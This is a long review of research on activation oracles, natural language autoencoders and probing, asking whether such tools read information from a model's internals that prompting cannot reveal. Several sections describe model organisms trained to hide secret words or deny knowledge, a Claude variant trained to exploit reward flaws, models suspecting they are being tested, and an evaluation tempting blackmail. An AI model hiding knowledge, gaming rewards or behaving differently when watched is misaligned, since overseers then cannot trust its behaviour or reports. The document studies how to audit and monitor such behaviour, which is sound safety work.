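*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model reads a phrase about the United States, and the verbalizer correctly names the country's currency. The target may have recalled the dollar and stored it in its activations, or the activations may have contained only the country's name and the verbalizer supplied the currency.

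Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on questions like this one. Li and colleagues repeated six of those tests with a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the model that received the target's input text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both had an average accuracy of 0.64, and Patchscopes had 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the baseline did best, with 0.68 against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test with the computations in a different order, its accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

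LIT tied with the baseline without receiving the text, so it must have recovered the subject of each question from the activations. But the subject is already in the text, and the score is no evidence that LIT extracted anything more.

For a second control, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstructed text and the question. When the models had the vectors from every token, their reconstructions were almost word for word, as the success of SIPIT would suggest. Llama again averaged 0.64 with these reconstructions.

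With only the last token's vector, the reconstructions usually kept the structure of the sentence but changed the details. For example, the reconstruction of a phrase about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 named the Emirates Stadium instead. Even so, Llama averaged 0.31 on the better set of these reconstructions. Patchscopes had averaged 0.38, but it inserted each vector at each of the copy's 32 layers in turn, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the 32 outputs. With one source layer and one insertion point, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

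Reconstructing the text is therefore enough to explain LIT's scores on these tests, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) have one model write out the text it can recover from a vector, without seeing the question, and a second model answer from that text alone. A reader can then check which details the first model recovered and which the second one added. On single vectors from Llama, this method scored 0.61, against 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers questions directly. These scores measure recovery of the input text, so they don't show whether either method can extract privileged information.

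### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people, each with a name, a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They fine-tuned the target on 500 short texts about each person but did not train the verbalizer on any of these texts. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person.

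In the first version of the dataset, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, is from Pakistan and likes cricket. LIT got 72% of the countries right, but the text-only baseline got 36% from the names alone. In the second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the facts, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. LIT's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time, even though the target had been trained on the shuffled ones.

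Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relied on its own associations. That is plausible, but the target started from the same base model, and fine-tuning may not have erased its older association between the name and Pakistan. If that association remained, the stereotype could have been in the activations too.

PersonaQA-Fantasy, the third version, removes the stereotypes. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The target model could complete sentences about such facts with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, but Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes.

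In the fourth control, only the verbalizer had learned the facts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and took the activations from an ordinary Llama. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. Patchscopes and LIT instead gave the dataset's answers at rates of 0.12 to 0.50.

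The table compares these results with those from a related test on 40 of the 200 people. In that test, the target had learned about all 200 people and the verbalizer had learned about only the other 160. The table also shows how often the target could state the facts itself, and the accuracy of linear probes trained on its activations.

| Attribute | Target's own recall | Probe | Patchscopes, target has facts | LIT, target has facts | Patchscopes, target lacks facts | LIT, target lacks facts |
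|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Removing the facts from the target did not lower the scores. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 with the facts and 0.37 without them, and LIT averaged 0.24 with them and 0.27 without. The comparison isn't exact, because the verbalizer's training had covered the people in the second test but not those in the first.

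Some of the right answers were probably guesses. With ten equally common answers, a single guess is right 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is 97%. The 32 outputs of Patchscopes are far from independent, but the extra attempts clearly help. On the shuffled dataset, an ordinary model with 32 attempts and no activations scored 19% on both sports and board games, not far below the 24% and 27% for Patchscopes. The target had never learned the fantasy facts, so the verbalizer did not get them from the target, whether it guessed them or had learned them itself.

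### What a score of zero can mean

The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are harder to interpret because a correct answer required the verbalizer to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. The image decoders had a similar problem with categories missing from their training data, even though the brain activity contained information about them.

The facts may also have been absent from the activations. The target recalled them when prompted for them, but "My name is Gravos Brixuna" is unlikely to make it retrieve a favourite board game.

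Even if the target did retrieve the facts, it may have done so in a later layer than the ones Li and colleagues read. Following earlier work, they read only layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that middle-to-late layers generally give better results than early ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tried to recover secret words from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their oracle was right 6% of the time when it read a layer halfway through the model and 41% when it read one three quarters of the way through.

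A good probe could have shown whether the facts were present, but the probes in this study averaged only 25%. With ten possible answers, guessing is right at least 10% of the time, and more often if some answers are common. The test set had only 40 people, so 18% on countries means seven right answers. Guessing among ten equally common countries would get seven or more right about one time in ten. The target could recall only 20% of the countries.

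The probes might also have missed facts that the activations encoded. Each probe was trained on only 160 vectors of 4,096 numbers and read one token in one layer. A probe on an ordinary Llama would have shown how much of the 25% came from guessing.

If the probes had clearly succeeded, the zeros would have been strong evidence against the verbalizers. As it is, the verbalizers may have failed to report the facts, or the activations may not have contained them. The fourth control doesn't have this ambiguity, because the facts weren't in any layer of the target.

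### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this critique, argue that broader training lets a verbalizer extract knowledge that the input text doesn't contain. Their clearest test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The researchers prompted each copy to reveal its word, passed the activations to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

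The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, so it could not have learned which copy had which word. Torrielli and colleagues point out that without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20, a baseline of 5%. The word "moon" comes from the oracle's own vocabulary, but its choice of "moon" over "gold" has to depend on the activations.

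In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B received a hidden, encoded instruction. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that uses internals. This is weaker evidence, because the secret was in the input, and the oracle might have reconstructed the encoded text and decoded it itself. In a third test, the oracle had to identify the user's gender, which the model had learned to assume while denying that it knew. On two of the three tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best method without access to internals. The strongest of those methods began a message from the user with words such as "The secret is" and had the model finish it.

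Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA dataset, which keeps real countries and foods that a verbalizer can name. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Part of the increase could come from better-phrased guesses. A good check would be to give the oracle another person's activations, which should lower its accuracy if its answers depend on them.

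They don't know how high these scores could go. Their target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations. Most attributes also had too few examples of each answer to train a probe.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. The tests use models with one narrow change, and for some practical tasks simple prompting may work as well. Results also depend on which tokens the oracle reads. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data found 4.4% of the secret words when it read the whole prompt and 21.6% when it read one well-chosen token. An auditor who doesn't already have the answers can't easily tell which token to choose.

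### Same words, different activations

A direct way to test for privileged information is to keep the text fixed and change the target's state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with two versions of each of a set of maths problems. One version included all the information needed to solve the problem, and the other left something out, such as the length of a swimming pool. They found 54 fragments of the target's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that didn't reveal which version it was working on. The oracle, given the activations over these fragments, produced the same answer for both versions in 53 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

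They also asked whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China. The oracle's answers indicated that it was, but the oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen and had learned about those topics from the same data. An ordinary Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because its training had weakened Qwen's censorship.

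The oracle did detect some things that the text did not show. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target's activations, the oracle detected a change before it was visible in the target's writing. The problem may therefore lie partly in what oracles learn to look for. In most training examples, the oracle has to produce nearby words, which rewards reconstructing the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote new training questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that would be hard to answer from the earlier text. This was the most helpful of their changes, although they describe the overall gains in capability as marginal.

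Training can also teach an oracle to leave information out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting the oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, the standard oracle recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secret words recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word only 35%. A probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so a verbalizer may omit a fact from its answer even when its activations encode it.

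### Confidence and the list of answers

An oracle that is right 21% of the time would be more useful if users could tell which answers to trust. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting confidence scores for answers about secret words, using 6,000 questions for each of four oracles.

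Asking the oracle for a number did not work. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time. A better method was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that agreed. The most accurate method gave the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them:

confidence in w = p(w) / (sum of p over the 20 words)

The table gives each oracle's accuracy with and without the list. AUROC here measures how well the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers.

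| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, with list | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Almost all the wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", not other words from the list. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, the correct word "blue" 0.06, and the other 19 candidates 0.04 in total. Its free answer is "secret", but when restricted to the list it answers "blue" with 60% confidence (0.06/0.10). The activations favoured the correct word over the other candidates, but the oracle gave a generic word a higher probability.

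The list is itself a prior, supplied by the investigator, that gives every word not on it a probability of zero. If the true word were "harbour" and the list omitted it, the method would still return "blue" with 60% confidence, even if the oracle had given "harbour" a probability of 0.20. All 20 secrets in this experiment were on the list. Guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time, so the high scores are good evidence that the activations distinguish these words. They don't show that an oracle could find a secret the investigator hadn't listed. Torrielli and colleagues call the case with no list and no labelled examples the hardest and the most important for auditing.

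Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't require a list. Bauer and colleagues found that single answers on a secret-word task were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases qualified.

However, agreement among repeated answers can't show where the answer came from. A verbalizer that strongly associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan could answer "Pakistan" 20 times out of 20, whatever the target had learned. In the secret-word task, the oracle has no prior knowledge of which word a particular copy is hiding, so scores calibrated on that task may be too high for questions about the real world. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer to match the target's when it receives the activations, its own knowledge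 can't explain the change.

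## Does reconstructing the activation keep a written explanation accurate?

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need such answers. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the description leaves out what the vector encodes, the rebuilt vector should be a poor match, so the reconstruction error can serve as the training signal.

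### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both parts from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation vector in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It reads the paragraphs and outputs a vector. The loss is

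L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the explanation and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's vector. Explained variance is 1 − L/V, where *V* is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean.

The reconstructor learns to predict vectors from explanations by regression. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making an explanation more probable if it leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

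Starting the verbalizer as a plain copy of the target model works poorly, because the copy has never received an activation vector in place of a token and writes nonsense. So the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this warm start, the explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

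The loss doesn't compare the explanation with the text that the target model was reading. If the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever a vector encoded Paris, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" into the vector for Paris, the loss would be as low as if the verbalizer had written "Paris". In early runs without the warm start, some explanations degenerated into garbled text while explained variance kept rising.

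### What the warm start contributes

The prior that makes the explanations readable can also affect their content. Claude's lists are guesses about what another model is "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente's team acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases. The style of the lists persists through training. Training also penalizes the verbalizer more as its word probabilities move further from those of its warm-started version, which keeps the text readable but also preserves habits the verbalizer learned from Claude.

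The reconstructor also uses what it learned in training. If an explanation names the wrong Korean king, the reconstructor can still infer that the text is about Korean royal history, which may be most of the information needed to rebuild the vector.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested the warm start by altering Claude's lists. They trained NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B with Anthropic's published code. In one run, they ended every list with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

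In another run, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished NLA's claims against the text.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

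The second NLA's explanations contained almost no true claims, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first. So explained variance is a poor guide to whether an explanation's claims are true.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary lists reached 0.67. Second, the false claims could be related to the truth in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. This is likely because their prompt asked for falsehoods related to the real features. They tested only one fairly small model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic had used.

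### How Anthropic checked the explanations

A confabulation is a specific claim that the source doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare an explanation's claims with the text the target model had read. In the figures Zhang and Turner cite for the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about entities such as people, and 24% about details. Many false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

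The team tried several ways to tell true claims from false ones, including deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a relevant false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Repetition was a more useful sign of accuracy in practice. When the NLA was run on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. But a verbalizer could also repeat an error if its own associations produced the same wrong name each time.

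They also looked for hidden codes, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered explained variance only slightly. Compressing the explanation or removing contradictions lowered it substantially, but those edits also delete content. The explanations agreed well with SAE features from the same activations, but SAE features tend to be broad and the NLA's claims specific, so this agreement mostly supports the explanations' general themes.

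### False words that help the reconstructor

Paraphrasing can't detect a code made of ordinary false statements, because a faithful paraphrase of a false statement makes the same false claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on a toy language model. The model read stories built from a template, and Dingeto took the activation partway through each story, so it was clear which facts the activation could contain.

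In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation described her at a market with a mirror, going on to paint. The reconstruction still scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" to another wrong word lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, so the reconstructor was relying on all three. The activation was taken before the story mentioned Mia's activity, so it couldn't have contained that detail.

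Codes like this appeared in all five ordinary training runs. The reconstructors trained with the verbalizers relied on 53% to 89% of the coded claims. When Dingeto scored the same explanations with a reconstructor that had been trained separately, it relied on 8% to 23% of them, but it still relied on true claims. So the codes were conventions that each verbalizer had developed with its own reconstructor.

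Dingeto found a different problem with Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. When specific claims were replaced one at a time with false alternatives, the score depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. Masking all the content words reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, but paraphrasing left it at 0.75. The explanations seem to help reconstruction mainly by conveying the general subject. This helps reconcile the result with Anthropic's deletion test, because deleting a sentence about a Korean king removes a clue to the subject, while replacing the king with another leaves the clue in place.

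As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model itself so that a linear probe can always read certain chosen facts from its activations. In the toy stories, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On the real language model Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. An independent probe read the same facts more reliably than the verbalizer expressed them. Facts not chosen in advance were no easier to read than before.

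### Useful explanations made of unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the usefulness and accuracy of explanations separately. One language model judge tested usefulness by answering questions about the text, or picking its true continuation from ten candidates, after seeing only the explanation. Another judge assessed accuracy by checking the explanation's claims against the text. This check excluded predictions about later text and claims about the model's internal computation, because the text can't confirm or refute them.

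They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For all four, the judge picked the true continuation at least 96% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Yet between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted. One passage explained that a singer used a stage name and gave his real name. The explanation included several real names for him, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the passage was about somebody's real name.

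The topic alone might be enough to reject most of the wrong continuations. For a harder test, Lek's team paired similar texts that give different answers to a question, as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" do to the question of who lent it. They then compared the probability of the correct answer when the judge read the right explanation and when it read the explanation of the other text:

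separation = log [ p(correct | right explanation) / p(correct | other explanation) ]

An explanation that conveyed only that somebody lent a book would score zero. When the team trained their own NLAs with Anthropic's method, separation rose during reinforcement learning from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. The right explanation initially made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other explanation did, and later about three to eleven times as probable. Most of this increase came from the other explanation becoming more misleading, which also means that explanations were becoming more specific to their texts.

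#### Does training increase confabulation?

In the same runs, confabulation rose with explained variance (the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96 for the three target models). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the measures. The correlation uses an index that gives half its weight to writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, and Anthropic's team also found that writing got worse. But the measures of unsupported content also rose when considered separately, by up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues count claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, while Anthropic's team measures verifiably false claims.

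This difference in definition probably isn't the only cause. Zhang and Turner's judge skipped claims it couldn't settle, and the share of true claims still fell by almost two thirds. Their target was a small open model, and Lek's were too, while Anthropic measured the trend on three Claude models. The open-model runs also limited explanations to 150 tokens, compared with about 500 in Anthropic's. Nobody has yet applied the same measure to both groups of models throughout training.

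### Information that the loss can't reward

Lek and colleagues also identify a weakness in the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four unit vectors, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), and the true one points right. An explanation that conveys only "horizontal" rules out two of the four, which is one bit of correct information.

The reconstructor has to output a single vector of length 1. Without the explanation, a guess of "right" has a squared error of 0 if the truth is right, 4 if it is left, and 2 if it is up or down, which averages 2. With the explanation, the error is 0 or 4, and the average is again 2. Every other guess also averages 2 in both cases. In general, the lowest possible error is

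2 − 2‖μ‖

where *μ* is the average of the vectors that fit the explanation. Left and right average to zero, as do all four together, so the loss gives the verbalizer no reward for writing "horizontal".

Now suppose the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6. Without the explanation, the probabilities are about 51% for right, 44% for up, 3% for down and 2% for left. The best estimate is the average of the four directions weighted by these probabilities, which is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the probability of right rises to about 95% and the estimate becomes (0.91, 0), with a squared error of 0.008.

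Their method, Flow-NLA, uses this task for training. The reconstructor learns to predict the noise in an activation with help from the explanation, and the verbalizer's reward is

−½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where *ε* is the noise, *ε̂* is the reconstructor's prediction of it and *λ* is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. The integral covers everything from nearly pure noise to a nearly clean activation. In the four-vector example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, the natural-logarithm equivalent of one bit.

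The table compares Flow-NLA with Anthropic's released NLAs and with the team's own runs of Anthropic's method. "Questions" is accuracy on questions about the text.

| Target model | NLA | Questions | Continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Rerun | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
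| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Rerun | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Rerun | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, but even in the best case most claims were unsupported. It is also unclear why the method helps. The four-vector example shows how a true but partial description can earn a reward, but it doesn't explain how a false one would lose it, and Lek's team accept that their reward could still favour unsupported wording. They also changed other parts of the training, such as scoring explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, and they caution against attributing the improvement to the new objective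 alone.

### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also use it to test an explanation by editing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly referred to a rabbit.

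The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's own activation at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

and *α* sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

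This is good evidence that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer correctly read a plan from the activation, because the same two texts would have given the same direction if a researcher had typed them without looking at the activation. The edit might also have promoted the word "mouse" regardless of what the model was planning.

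Another experiment avoids the problem with the word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalized, changing only "reward" to "penalty". Steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the model's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

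### Testing a belief that nobody can observe

A reader can check claims about the input against the text, but the most valuable claims would be about what a model is thinking and hasn't written down. Anthropic particularly wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it might then behave better than in ordinary use. Nobody can look up the correct answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken this suspicion and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed accordingly.

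A response from Claude Opus 4.6 counted as "aware" if at least one of the explanations taken at 50 random tokens in it referred to an evaluation. Under this rule, if one explanation in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware, and if one in a hundred did, about 39% would. A comparison with ordinary use is therefore essential. Among 50 transcripts of people using Claude for programming, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

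The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like everyday requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within noise.

These two comparisons share a weakness. A multiple-choice chemistry question looks like an exam, and the verbalizer might infer "benchmark" from an activation that encodes only the exam format. Making the question sound casual would remove that clue even if the target model had never represented the question as part of a benchmark.

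The third test changed the activations directly. The team computed a direction from the difference in activations between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The increase is partly unsurprising, because the team had added the idea of a test to the activations the verbalizer was reading. The decrease is more informative, because it suggests that the original explanations depended on something related to testing that was already in the activations.

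The team recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, because it can't be read as the probability that the model believes it is being tested. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA flagged, and explanations for tokens right beside those statements didn't mention the suspicion.

### Do the explanations help people predict behaviour?

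NLAs did well in an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. The training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. An AI investigator with an NLA could find the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data, and the study sometimes appeared by name in the NLA's explanations.

The NLA started as a copy of this altered model, so the verbalizer's own weights also contained knowledge of the study. An auditor looking for the secret may not care which copy it comes from, but the result doesn't show that all the information came from the activations. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws rather than the general idea of exploiting them, which is some evidence that the activations mattered.

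Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the same kinds of tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. Three of the four researchers had also worked on NLAs. Their benchmark, CHIVE, starts with an unexpected behaviour from a model, then measures whether editing the prompt changes it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returned a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

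Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would make a difference, either from the transcript alone or with help from an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions. Across variations on the Gemma test, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004. The NLA's explanations usually covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

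Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better on deliberately altered models because a planted secret shows up as something that isn't in the prompt. A natural cause is usually in the prompt already, among many other things that have no effect. The test is also limited because the tools could only read activations, not change them, and because no one knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

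The team also questioned whether Anthropic had needed NLAs to come up with the explanations in its own case studies. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's explanations indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen's team described this behaviour and three others to older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and might have hinted at them, but a researcher clearly could have reached these ideas without reading any activations.

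Anthropic still has reasons to want tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's output may reveal less about why it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

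## Can interventions show what the network uses?

A network can carry information that its later layers don't use. Suppose one layer stores two numbers, one for the tense of a sentence and one for its topic, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1. A probe on the first layer can read the tense perfectly, but changing the number that stores it makes no difference to the output. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

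### Properties the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether probes could still find it. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses, and repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and the object.

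The table shows probe accuracy for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
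| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless hardly changed the scores. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell when the networks started from random ones. Even then, accuracy stayed above 50%. The probes couldn't have memorized the relevant words, because none of those words appeared in both the training and test data.

The control was imperfect because Ravichander's team sorted sentences with automatic rules that agreed with existing tense labels about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with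 smaller internal states kept less information about it.

### Removing what a probe can read

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors, then removed the directions that the classifier read. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is

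h′ = h − (w · h)w

Other directions may still reveal the property, so they trained a new classifier on what was left and removed its directions too. They repeated this until a classifier did about as well as always guessing the most common label. They then passed the reduced vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how many words it still predicted correctly.

Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

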